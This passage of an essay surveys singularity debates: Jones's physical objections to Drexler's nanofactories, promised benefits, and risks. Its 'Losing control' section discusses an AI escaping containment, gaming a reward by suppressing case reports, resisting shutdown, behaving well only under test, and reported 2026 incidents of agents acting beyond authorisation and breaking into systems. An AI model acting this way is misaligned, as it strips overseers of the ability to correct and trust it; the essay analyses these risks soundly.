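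He has turned out to be only partly wrong. AI companies made much of their progress by running learning algorithms on ever more computing power, without first explaining human intelligence, much as Bostrom had guessed. However, people still had to invent the algorithms and collect the training data, which no factory could have supplied. The companies also used chips from conventional plants, so AI that writes most of its makers' code evidently did not need a nanofactory. A superintelligence might still need far more computing power than such plants can provide.

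Nanotechnologists had argued since their first conference in 1989 about whether AI or nanotechnology would arrive first, which Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* calls a "perennial question". Foresight considered Drexler's forecast of automated design already fulfilled, since nobody could design a modern microprocessor with pencil and paper. It guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

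Hall gave the same order in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*. He thought both fields had drifted from their founding aims towards useful gadgets and had lost what he called autogeny, a technology's capacity to help build its successor. A GPS unit that plans routes and speaks English does not help build the next AI device, though it would have astonished the AI researchers of the 1960s. Hall expected AI to regain autogeny during the 2010s and nanotechnology to do so during the 2020s, after which virtually everything would start changing at the pace of Moore's law.

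His order looks right, although AI began to do a substantial share of AI research only in 2025 and 2026. Others had expected nanotechnology much earlier. In a 2005 commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Treder felt safe in saying that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. Drexler's own record is no better. A reader commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that in 1995 Drexler expected complete assemblers by 2026.

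### Jones's objections

Richard Jones thinks the delay has physical causes. He accepts that molecular machines can work, since living cells are full of them, but he objects to the design in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which scales down conventional mechanical engineering, using gears, bearings and shafts made of diamond-like material. In 2005 he turned his objections into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on his blog Soft Machines, which is named after his book on the subject.

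One problem is heat. At room temperature every part of a machine jiggles, and the typical displacement is

displacement = √(kT / s)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the stiffness of whatever holds the part in place. For comparison, neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Jiggle at room temperature | Jiggle in liquid nitrogen |
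|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 nm | 0.10 nm |
| 1 | 0.064 nm | 0.033 nm |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 0.010 nm |
| 100 | 0.006 nm | 0.003 nm |

Small parts are also less stiff. Shrinking a part tenfold in every dimension makes it a tenth as stiff and increases its thermal vibration about 32-fold relative to its length.

Advocates of molecular manufacturing had considered this. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a robotic arm of a few million atoms, 100 nanometres long and 30 across, that should be able to position its tip to within a small fraction of an atom's diameter. The claim is plausible because a solid diamond rod of that size, fixed at one end, would have a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre. An arm with joints would be less stiff.

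Jones accepts that *Nanosystems* correctly handles the jiggling at the tip of one arm, but he doubts this is enough. A factory needs many parts that fit together, each on a mounting that also jiggles. In the simulations he had seen, the software held the mountings fixed.

Surface chemistry is another problem. Atoms at the surface of a crystal lack neighbours on one side, so they often rearrange themselves into a more stable pattern. A machine part a few nanometres wide, such as a gear, is mostly surface and would lose its designed shape if its surface atoms rearranged. Jones cites quantum simulations in which diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged their surfaces spontaneously, even at low temperature.

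Surfaces also stick and rub, which matters more in small machines because the ratio of surface to volume grows tenfold when a machine shrinks tenfold. Many micromachines already fail because their parts seize up. Drexler expected very little friction between atomically smooth diamond surfaces. Jones replies that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where researchers could compare them with molecular simulations. A moving part loses energy to random vibration whenever its bonds stretch so far that force is no longer proportional to distance. The resulting heat makes chemical rearrangement more likely, so the problems can make each other worse.

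The machines would need motors too. *Nanosystems* gives only an outline of an ingenious electrostatic design, roughly a Van de Graaff generator running backwards. Its electrons would have to tunnel across tiny gaps. Tunnelling current typically changes about tenfold when a gap changes by 0.1 nanometres, so vibration that a gear could tolerate might ruin the motor.

Finally, the machinery would have to work in a near-perfect vacuum, because stray molecules would stick to it and react. Yet it would also have to take in raw materials. If a device took in a million molecules a second, and its valve let in one water molecule for every billion correct ones, about 86 water molecules would get in each day. Cells do have selective pumps, but those are flexible and make mistakes, which a cell can tolerate.

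### What cells do differently

For something the size of a protein, water is as thick as molasses and inertia hardly matters. Water molecules constantly hit it, and it tends to stick to whatever it touches. Cells make use of these conditions. Their components drift at random until they meet a partner that fits, many structures assemble themselves, and molecular motors depend on thermal noise to change shape and move.

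Cells don't use standard parts. In Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, Jones describes a channel in squid nerves built from a protein that the cell can alter at up to 13 places, so the possible combinations give 4.5 × 10^15 slightly different channels. A microprocessor, by contrast, works only if hundreds of millions of transistors are nearly identical.

Drexler had argued that the existence of living cells proves that advanced nanotechnology is possible. Jones accepts this argument for machines that work as cells do, but not for a miniature version of a car factory.

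### The replies

Drexler complained by email about Jones's Physics World article, *The future of nanotechnology*. As Jones reports it, Drexler argued that evolution has never explored molecular machines that work without water, so biology is not proof that its own methods are the best available. Jones answered that a design is optimal only for a particular environment. He did not rule out diamond machinery at 3 degrees above absolute zero in a hard vacuum, but thought machines for ordinary conditions were much more interesting, mainly because of their medical uses. A reader pointed out that Drexler's analyses were for room temperature, and that a device could be dry inside and meet water only at its outer surface.

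Drexler's reply is that evolution never tried dry machinery, so the absence of diamond gears in nature is weak evidence against them. But this also weakens his own case, because it means cells are not evidence that dry machinery works. The case then rests on calculation. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) relies on computer models of stiff structures, which he says show that factory-style systems could work at high speed. Even the sceptical *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* calls his 1991 thesis an impressive first attempt, given the computers of the time, and describes some of the criticism as unfair.

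Two other nanotechnologists, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, answered Jones's IEEE Spectrum article point by point. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, call his objections "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". (Mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by mechanically guiding molecules into place.) They make several technical claims:

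- Most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface.
- Surfaces whose atoms don't line up can slide over each other with extremely little friction, an effect that experiments have confirmed.
- Sealed housings would protect the gears from the surrounding fluid.

On the first claim, *The hard limits of hard nanotech* cites adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond capped with hydrogen, which melts at 270°C and recrystallises without turning to graphite. Jones replies that stability depends on size and shape, so somebody has to calculate or test the stability of each part. He answers the claim about friction similarly, saying that diamond slides well because it is stiff, but parts a few nanometres wide would be rather floppy. A sealed housing works for a computer chip because only electrical signals need to pass in and out,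 whereas a medical robot has to exchange molecules with the blood.

Freitas and Merkle also wrote that diamond nanomachinery had received "zero years" of intense research, so the fact that nobody had built it proved little. Jones found the "zero years" claim hard to accept, because both men had worked on the subject professionally and more than 1,300 papers had cited the first demonstration of moving single atoms. But few of those papers were about building diamond machinery, so the two sides were partly counting different kinds of research.

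Commentators also disagreed about whether engineers could treat matter as digital. Chris Phoenix argued that atoms snap into position as they bond, so small errors in placement correct themselves, as small errors in voltage do in a transistor. Jones objected on Soft Machines that transistors on a chip are all alike, while bonds on a surface differ with their surroundings, so each kind of site might need its own procedure. Phoenix expected a few tools to be enough, with small adjustments to their paths. Only experiments on many different sites could settle the question.

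### What Jones doesn't rule out

The Foresight Institute had already had a similar dispute with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who called molecular assemblers impossible. Smalley first argued that assemblers would need "magic fingers" to hold every atom, and later that they would have to work in water, as enzymes do, which would limit what they could make. Foresight's *Is the Revolution Real?* replies that many enzymes also work in dry solvents, and some on vapours. It describes a reaction, calculated by Merkle and a colleague, in which a tool carries a reactive carbon atom to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface and lets it bond there. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. Foresight concluded that molecular manufacturing needs hard engineering but no new basic science.

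Jones's position is more moderate than Smalley's. IEEE Spectrum said on its contents page that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics", but Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* points out that Jones never said this. In his book, he says he does not think the approach fundamentally contradicts any physical law. He later wrote that "none of my objections amounts to a proof of physical impossibility", but added that what physics permits is not necessarily likely, let alone inevitable. The same caution applies to Vinge's view that a singularity will happen if it can.

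Jones wrote that machines that worked only in cold and vacuum would have almost no economic importance. In the comments on the Soft Machines post *Coming soon (or not)*, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov replied that a factory could pay for itself even if it needed a high vacuum and liquid helium, provided it mass-produced solar cells or more factories with almost no labour. Jones answered that industrial processes needing either are "very, very painful and expensive", and that cooling with liquid nitrogen would only halve the thermal jiggling.

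Anissimov's argument is stronger in principle, since chip factories already use vacuum chambers to make products that work outside them. A factory can also use large conventional equipment to purify its raw materials before they reach the delicate parts, which a robot in the bloodstream can't do. Jones's objections are therefore much stronger against Kurzweil's medical nanobots than against a nanofactory.

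### Where atomically precise manufacturing stands

Around 2014, the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* conceded that Jones's questions were still largely unanswered. Work on simulating the machine parts had stopped around 2008. Researchers had made substantial progress with DNA, but nobody had published a detailed route from that work to machines that make and break strong bonds with atomic precision, and then to a nanofactory.

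Jones reviewed the field again in 2025 in *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines). He notes that Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025, a few years before superhuman AI. AI has made huge progress since that prediction, but Drexler's kind of manufacturing "remains largely unrealised".

Researchers can place individual atoms with the fine tip of a scanning probe microscope. Around 1990 Don Eigler of IBM used one to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. But Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* cautions that moving atoms on a prepared surface is a long way from building complex structures at will. The company Zyvex studied diamond mechanosynthesis on computers and concluded that it was physically possible but wouldn't work in the laboratory. It turned to silicon, where the tip only removes hydrogen atoms from chosen places and ordinary chemistry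 handles the remaining steps.

A related technique now makes useful devices. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit processor built by placing phosphorus atoms precisely in silicon. This is atomic-scale manufacturing, but the processor has only a handful of placed atoms and no moving parts.

DNA can form more complicated shapes. Because a strand binds to its matching sequence, designers can choose sequences that fold into a planned structure. Jones accepts that this amounts to digitally specified matter within a narrow range of materials. However, the structures are soft and assemble themselves in water.

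Protein design has advanced quickly, with much help from AI. David Baker, who pioneered the field, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that split a common type of strong bond. These enzymes are progress towards the missing step that Foresight described, but each one speeds up one kind of reaction on molecules that drift into it. A nanofactory would have to carry out long sequences of different reactions at chosen places.

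It would also need enormous numbers of tools. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considers a two-kilogram scanning probe that adds ten carbon atoms a second. At that rate, the probe would take about 3 × 10^17 years to process its own weight (the center's own figure is even longer, apparently because of an arithmetic error). An arm of three million atoms would take only three and a half days at the same rate. Miniature tools could therefore reproduce their own mass quickly, but somebody has to make the first ones by other means.

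### Could AI close the gap?

Jones considers three explanations for the slow progress. The first is political. Many advocates believe a hostile scientific establishment blocked the research. He doubts this because young scientists can make a career by proving Nobel laureates wrong, and American disputes did not constrain researchers in China. The second is that the early advocates underestimated the practical difficulties. The third is that they drew the wrong lesson from biology and tried to build rigid machines where soft ones work better.

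He writes that AI might plausibly solve the problem if politics had caused it, but that it is uncertain whether AI would help if the cause is more fundamental. In his view, recent progress in AI has not produced the connection between machine intelligence and control over the physical world that Kurzweil's forecast requires.

If the practical explanation is right, AI could help more than Jones suggests. A capable AI could search through thousands of designs for a stable gear or a selective valve, the sort of work that stopped around 2008. It would still have to wait for experiments wherever simulations were unreliable. Even the third explanation counts mainly against diamond machinery, because a superintelligence could use soft machines instead. Jones himself thinks such machines may eventually achieve some of nanotechnology's radical goals, by a different and longer route.

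### Which singularities need a nanofactory

If molecular manufacturing proved impossible, Vinge's singularity could still happen, since all his routes to a superhuman intellect rely on computers or biology. An intelligence explosion could also happen, but it would have to wait for conventional chip plants to produce better hardware, so more of the acceleration would have to come from software. Software might also produce change that people can't follow, which is all a prediction horizon requires.

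Hanson's predicted jump in growth does not rely on nanotechnology either. Machines large enough to see might even be able to copy themselves. The discussion of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites Carl Feynman's estimate that such machinery could double every five weeks, which would mean more than thousandfold growth in a year if materials and energy kept up. Nobody has tested the estimate, but exponential growth in production does not in principle require atomic precision.

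Kurzweil's version of the singularity would lose the most without molecular nanotechnology. He expected tiny robots to scan the brain, connect it to computers and repair the body. Without them, merging people and machines by 2045 would need another kind of interface, and uploading would need another kind of scanner. Soft devices might do part of the medical work, but Jones expects them to develop gradually from today's drug-delivery particles. The sudden, cheap control over all matter that Drexler described would not happen.

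Jones wrote in an Observer forecast that he did not expect Kurzweil's singularity, because of "some stubborn physics". He had already conceded on his blog that one could imagine a singularity without molecular nanotechnology, and added that he might have different arguments against that. His physical objections are therefore a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's timetable for the body and brain, but not to doubt that machines could surpass human intelligence.

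A superintelligence without nanofactories would still depend on mines, power stations and chip plants, and on the people who run them, at least until robots could do their work. People might then stop understanding the changes around them well before they lost control of them.

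## The case that a singularity would be good

Anyone who calls a singularity good is making a prediction, and Vinge's idea seems to rule predictions out. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes the event as a point where "our models must be discarded". Those models include our ideas about what makes people better off. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could predict whether the result would be good or bad.

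Few advocates take the singularity metaphor literally. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, but he says only that seeing past it is difficult, not that it is impossible.

### What people could know in advance

Bostrom argued in 1998 that we can make some predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its goals. He expected it to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour.

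Whether a singularity would be good also depends on the superintelligence's values. Bostrom argued that people can influence these values because they will build the first superintelligence or become it. Its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit its values. A forecaster can therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out where each would lead. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because each possible set of values would put events on a track that they would then follow to its end.

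Even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter does that, or to imagine living in it. But we could still roughly compare that world with others. Most people would prefer it to Bostrom's other example, in which a superintelligence turns the universe into as many park benches as possible.

The argument works only if the makers give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom thought they would fail only through a serious mistake, but Hall was less confident. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he observed that corporations already relied on data-mining systems that no manager understood. He thought it a very short step from there to a system that makes more profitable decisions than the managers do. Such systems could end up running much of civilisation without anyone having chosen profit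 as its goal.

Competition could also erode the makers' values. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores futures in which uncontrolled evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates what people care about. The track hypothesis is therefore most likely to hold if one superintelligence, or a stable group of them, stays in charge.

Hall came to see the singularity as more predictable. In 2006 he defined it as the point where greater intelligences control so much that "mere humans can't predict what happens next". By 2009 he was telling Foresight Institute readers that the coming revolution was "not as opaque as it's cracked up to be", because AI would acquire the same knowledge that human scientists would have, only sooner. If he is right, a singularity would be about as good as the future people would have reached anyway, plus the benefit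 of reaching it early and minus any harm from the speed. However, societies with the same knowledge can use it very differently, as North and South Korea do.

Hall's *The Age of Virtuous Machines* adds a moral reason for optimism. He argues that humans became better as they became smarter, and that machines freed from our animal heritage should become better still. Bostrom had already rejected this kind of inference, because a superintelligence need not have a human psychology and would have no reason to replace its basic goals. The humans who became kinder as they learned more already had some sympathy for one another, so their history is poor evidence about a mind that starts without any.

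### The promised goods

Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* (2006) introduces a magazine article in which Kurzweil predicts an end to illness, hunger, poverty and pollution, and says people will live as long as they choose. He proposes a mechanism for each change.

The first benefit claimed for a singularity is better health. Kurzweil expected doctors to switch off disease-causing genes, and later to send billions of nanobots through the bloodstream to destroy germs, remove toxins and correct errors in DNA. After that, he expected people to move to a software-based existence and keep backup copies of themselves. He thought society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. Drugs that silence genes have reached patients since 2018, but disease remains widespread.

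He also cites an estimate by Robert Freitas, the nanotechnologist who later replied to Jones, that eliminating half of medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to 150, and eliminating 99 percent would raise it above 1,000. These numbers are plausible only if the treatments stop ageing as well as cure diseases. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age postpones each level of risk by eight years. Even a 99 percent cut would add only about 53 years. But if people kept the death rate of Americans in their early twenties, roughly one in 1,000 a year, they would live for about 1,000 years on average.

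Machines that make more machines would create material abundance. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who wrote *The Spike*, a book about the singularity, writes in *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and “Feelies”* (The Futurist, 2006) that molecular manufacturing would let people copy "the very engines of productivity" cheaply. He expected this to solve shortages of food and water and provide clean power.

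Hall expects abundance to come from economic growth, and his argument doesn't depend on molecular manufacturing. He argues in a Foresight Institute essay that smarter machines matter because they do whatever needs doing faster and more easily. Once they do most physical and intellectual work, he expects the economy to grow by 70 to 100 percent a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply output by 200 to 1,000, compared with 1.6 at the 5 percent he took as normal. If everyone's income rose 200-fold, a person living on $3 a day would have $600 a day.

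A 200-fold increase in output would not make life 200 times better, though. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 6*, Hall says a text editor he used around 1980 gave him at least a tenth of the value of his newer one, with about one hundred-thousandth of the computing. He expects AI and nanotechnology to show the same diminishing returns, because people meet their most valuable needs first. His forecasts are therefore modest by the standards of this debate. By 2100 he expects a base on Mars, about five times as much comfortable living space as now, and more people living on the oceans than lived on the whole planet when he wrote. He tells readers to relax, since the really strange changes should not come until after mid-century.

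Extra wealth helps people more the less they have, which strengthens the case for a singularity that benefits the poor. Their first clean water and medicine are worth far more than another luxury for a rich person, so most of the good depends on who gets the output.

Kurzweil's third promise is a larger mind. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, all of them slow, and he expected nanobots to add fast virtual ones. Machines can also copy what they know directly, whereas a violinist can't copy the connections in her brain to a student and has to teach by talking and demonstrating. He thought people whose brains were online could download skills. Of his promises, this one depends most on the medical nanobots that Jones doubts.

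Faster discovery, the last of these goods, would help deliver the others. Sam Altman made a recent version of the case in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He adds that progress would look very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. Vinge once went further, suggesting that after a singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. In 1998 he accepted a critic's examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach, but he still thought extreme successes were possible.

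Several of these forecasters have a financial interest in their forecasts. Altman runs a company whose income depends on customers and investors believing in AI. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* points out that Kurzweil co-founded a business that sells longevity supplements. He advises people to stay alive until better treatments arrive. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't gain from the forecasts, though they don't make the forecasts false.

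### Poverty, politics and technology

In February 2009 Kurzweil and others announced Singularity University, with Google as a sponsor and a site at a NASA research centre. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009), students from ten fields would spend nine weeks learning about each other's disciplines and looking for ways to overcome poverty, hunger and pandemics.

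The technology writer Peter Glaskowsky wondered on his blog whether the founders believed that technology held the solutions. He thought classes in philosophy, theology, politics, sociology and history would be more useful, because those subjects are closer to the causes of social problems. Hall, quoting him for the Foresight Institute, conceded much of this. He wrote that twentieth-century technology could already cure all three problems, and that they persist mainly because bad governments prevent people from using it.

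Hall then replied that humanity has had philosophy, theology and politics for most of history, with poor results. He claimed that technology has solved the problems it addressed, while those that depended on politics remain unsolved.

His rule oversimplifies history. Legislatures, not machines, abolished slavery in most of the world. Many other successes needed both politics and technology. Edward Jenner introduced a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until the 1970s, when an international campaign supported by both the United States and the Soviet Union eradicated it. *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley* (2006) lists social safety nets, a political invention, alongside antibiotics among the things people lacked two centuries ago.

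Hall's concession also weakens his reply, because governments that block existing cures can block better ones. In the same essay, he applies Amdahl's law to argue that non-technological bottlenecks dominate even if the technology is perfect and free. Bad government is such a bottleneck, so the law applies to his own case for better cures.

A better version of his reply is that technology can reduce how much a solution depends on good government. Freeze-dried smallpox vaccine stayed potent without refrigeration, so vaccinators could work in places with a poor or no electricity supply. A village with solar panels doesn't have to wait for the state to build a power line. Nanofactories, if they worked, would reduce this dependence much further, although soldiers could confiscate them as easily as they confiscate grain.

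Hall suggests another way around the problem in a later Foresight Institute essay. He argues that anyone who could build a formal system with common sense would understand something that corporations and governments badly lack, and could perhaps use that understanding to improve them. This would respond to Glaskowsky on his own terms, since the machine would help with politics instead of replacing it. The proposal assumes that the people in power want their institutions to work better for others.

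Some AI developers now accept much of Glaskowsky's point. In a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei is less confident that AI can solve inequality and slow growth than that it can invent fundamental technologies. He argues that intelligence brings obvious returns in technology, but that human constraints hold an economy back. For example, patients may distrust a treatment that works, and corruption and poverty reinforce each other. Because Amodei sells AI, his doubts are more credible than his enthusiasm would be. Altman makes a similar concession when he refers to good governance.

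*Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007) accuses futurist movements of favouring "technofixes over engagement with structural social problems". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepts that nanobots and superintelligent AI may arrive within a century, but argues that we still need to deal with war, poverty and disease. His point holds even if Hall is right about the distant future, because a nanofactory in 2040 won't help a child who is hungry this year.

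### Would a very long life be good?

Broderick was amazed that many people reject indefinite life even as an ideal. They ask how life could be sweet without the pain of losing it. In his 1998 comments on Vinge, he grants that hunger improves a meal, but doesn't think the principle holds in general. Freedom doesn't require a class of slaves, and healthy people don't need someone else to be dying of cancer to enjoy their health. He compares the defence of death to the consolations of a prisoner who has lost any taste for escape.

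He says people could do whatever they wished with so much time. Some would waste it, as people waste seventy years now. Others might find endless life unbearable and end it, and he says we should respect their choice. But he expects most people to grow. We now spend perhaps a quarter of our lives learning to be human and another quarter in failing health. Friends smile at a fifty-year-old who takes up the violin, but doing so would be ordinary for someone with centuries ahead.

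This deals well with the claim that good things need their opposites, but the philosopher Bernard Williams had made a different objection in 1973, using a play about a woman who has lived for 342 years and become frozen with boredom. Williams argued that a person with a fixed character would eventually exhaust everything she cares about. If her character changed enough to give her new interests, it would be unclear why the earlier woman should look forward to them. Vinge made a similar point in his reply to Broderick. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but to live for a million he would have to become something much greater, which he didn't object to.

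Williams's argument is a reason to doubt that living forever would be good, but it is a much weaker reason to die at eighty, because few people have run out of interests by then. Broderick's proposal also lets anyone who has run out choose to die.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, quoted in *Hutter on Singularity*, expects life to become less valuable once people can copy it cheaply. People take risks in computer games that they would never take in real life, because they can start again. Hutter thinks laws against experimenting on intelligent software might never appear. He is mainly predicting how people would behave. Backups might make cruelty easier, but it would be just as bad, because a copied mind can still suffer however many backups exist.

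The sociologist Richard Eckersley doubts all of these benefits. In The Futurist's *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (2006), he reports that almost nobody in his audiences finds the vision inspiring, and asks why anyone should pursue it. He thinks health and happiness come from personal, social and spiritual ties, and that Kurzweil's future has almost no connection to these. Kurzweil answers that disease used to destroy families. He is right, and past technology did a lot of good, but it doesn't follow that someone who already has antibiotics and a safety net would be happier with a brain implant.

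### From possible goods to acceptable risks

An advocate can mean that the promised goods are possible, that most people will receive them, or that they justify the danger of trying. Evidence for the first claim leaves the other two open. The main advocates defend them to very different extents:

| Author | Are the goods possible? | Will most people share them? | Do they justify the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
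| Kurzweil | Yes, by the 2040s | Yes, because technology becomes cheaper | Yes, with much more spending on defences |
| Broderick | Yes, if current trends continue | Perhaps, if nanofactories can't make weapons | Leaves this open and wants early public debate |
| Hall | Yes, with diminishing returns | Bad governments may prevent it | Hopes that smarter machines will be more moral |
| Altman | Yes, starting in the 2030s | Makes cheap, wide access a goal | Only if people solve the problem of control first |
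| Amodei | Yes, especially in science | Much less certain | Yes, but at a slower pace |

Kurzweil makes the most complete case, but it has a gap on superintelligence. He believes that people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, but writes in the 2006 article that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". If so, more spending on defences would not help. He relies instead on the machines being partly human, because people will have merged with them or modelled them on the brain. The AI systems of 2026 are neither merged with people nor modelled on the brain, although they learn from human writing.

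He also argues from history. People two centuries ago would have thought it mad to accept a world with hydrogen bombs, he says, yet hardly anyone today would go back to their short, poor and disease-ridden lives. But only the survivors of a gamble can say they are glad they took it, and nobody could have said so if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962.

Comparing expected years of life can make almost any gamble look worthwhile. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a singularity would either give her 1,000 more years or kill her immediately. If she only wants to maximise her expected years, she should accept any risk of death below 96 percent. Most people would refuse at a far lower risk, which is sensible if they value the nine-hundredth year less than the next one. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

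Advocates are right to count the harm of delay too. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the population. Even if a singularity would have saved them all, postponing it for a year would be worthwhile, counting only present lives, if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if the cures would take time to arrive or reach only some people, and far smaller if we also count future generations.

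## The case that a singularity would be bad

Critics of the singularity fear at least four outcomes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. People might lose control of superintelligent machines and perhaps die as a result. Someone might use the new technologies to kill huge numbers of people. The benefits might go to a small group. Or everyone might survive in comfort but have nothing important left to decide or do.

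### Losing control

Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to help people control it. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

Vinge also doubted that people could keep it locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited contact with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. For every minute the masters have to think, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out, even without being smarter than the masters.

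However, Vinge imagined a human in the house, who would naturally want to leave. Bostrom thinks a machine would keep the values its makers gave it, so disaster would require them to accidentally give it a goal they didn't intend. Suppose they want a machine to cure a disease and reward it whenever the number of reported cases falls. It could earn the reward by curing patients or by stopping doctors from reporting cases. If it had learned to minimize reports, more intelligence would only make it better at suppressing them.

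Later writers, including Bostrom, extended the argument to explain why a machine might try to escape, like Vinge's prisoner. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch you off, so a machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to escape even if it didn't value freedom for its own sake.

Bostrom treated the mistake as avoidable, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods make it almost certain. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and what it ends up pursuing may be only loosely related to what they rewarded. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that they later learned to satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Many experts are less pessimistic and put the chance that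 AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent.

The best reply is that developers don't have to get everything right first time. They build a series of systems, each more capable than the last, and can correct bad goals while the systems are still too weak to do much damage. Present systems also learn from human writing and mostly do what people ask, so they start much closer to human values than a machine whose only goal is to make park benches. This reply works better if progress is gradual, because an intelligence explosion would leave little time between generations for corrections. It also assumes that faults will show up early, but a system that can recognise a test might behave well only while people are testing it.

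In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their authorisation, and some broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents support part of the objection, because the agents used methods nobody had asked for and barriers engineers had relied on failed. But some of those barriers were badly configured, people eventually detected and stopped the agents, and breaking rules to complete a task is different from having a lasting aim that conflicts with human survival. The incidents make unintended behaviour in future systems much more credible. They are weaker evidence that people could not correct it, which the argument that AI would cause human extinction also depends on.

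### Weapons that copy themselves

A machine can be dangerous without goals of its own, because a person can supply them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he writes, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

Joy also expected many more people to have access to these weapons. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large-scale work. The new technologies would need only knowledge, so he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing them for profit, which would make them much harder to contain than secrets in a government laboratory.

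Suppose 10,000 groups could each build such a weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one group uses it is about 10 percent in one year and 63 percent over ten. Nearly all the groups are harmless, but there are so many that the total risk is high.

Joy took his worst case for nanotechnology from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler calculated that a machine able to copy itself in 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, if they didn't run short of materials. People called this scenario "grey goo", and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

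Drexler later came to think that the fear of grey goo was itself harmful, complaining in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that it had hampered public debate and distracted people from research and from strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. A nanofactory could still make the parts for another nanofactory, but the tools inside it, like a lathe, could not survive and reproduce outdoors. Drexler still accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible, but argued that manufacturers had no need to build them.

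This deals with accidents much better than with deliberate misuse. A manufacturer would gain nothing from a machine that copies itself in the wild, but a terrorist might. A nanofactory could also make ordinary weapons quickly and cheaply, which would be dangerous even without gray goo. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and it hasn't happened. But germs already copy themselves, so his argument about genetic engineering doesn't depend on whether nanomachines can work.

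Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of nanomachines that would serve as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that the shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He concluded that the side effects of developing any such shield would be at least as dangerous as the threat. That conclusion is too sweeping, because vaccines and air filters protect people from germs, and air filters could not be used to cause a global catastrophe.

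Joy therefore preferred relinquishment. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agree that self-replication is a profound challenge, but object that prophets of technology ignore the society around it, which makes the threats look larger than they are and the solutions look smaller. Laws, institutions and habits all affect what people do with an invention.

This is a good reply when society can act before the damage is done. Many companies that make custom DNA, for example, check orders for dangerous sequences. The reply is less reassuring about a germ that has already escaped, since it could spread around the world faster than a legislature could pass a law.

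### A singularity for the few

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford commented on Vinge's idea in 1998 that most of humanity won't take part. He argued that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, meaning that glitches, power failures and other friction always interrupt runaway growth.

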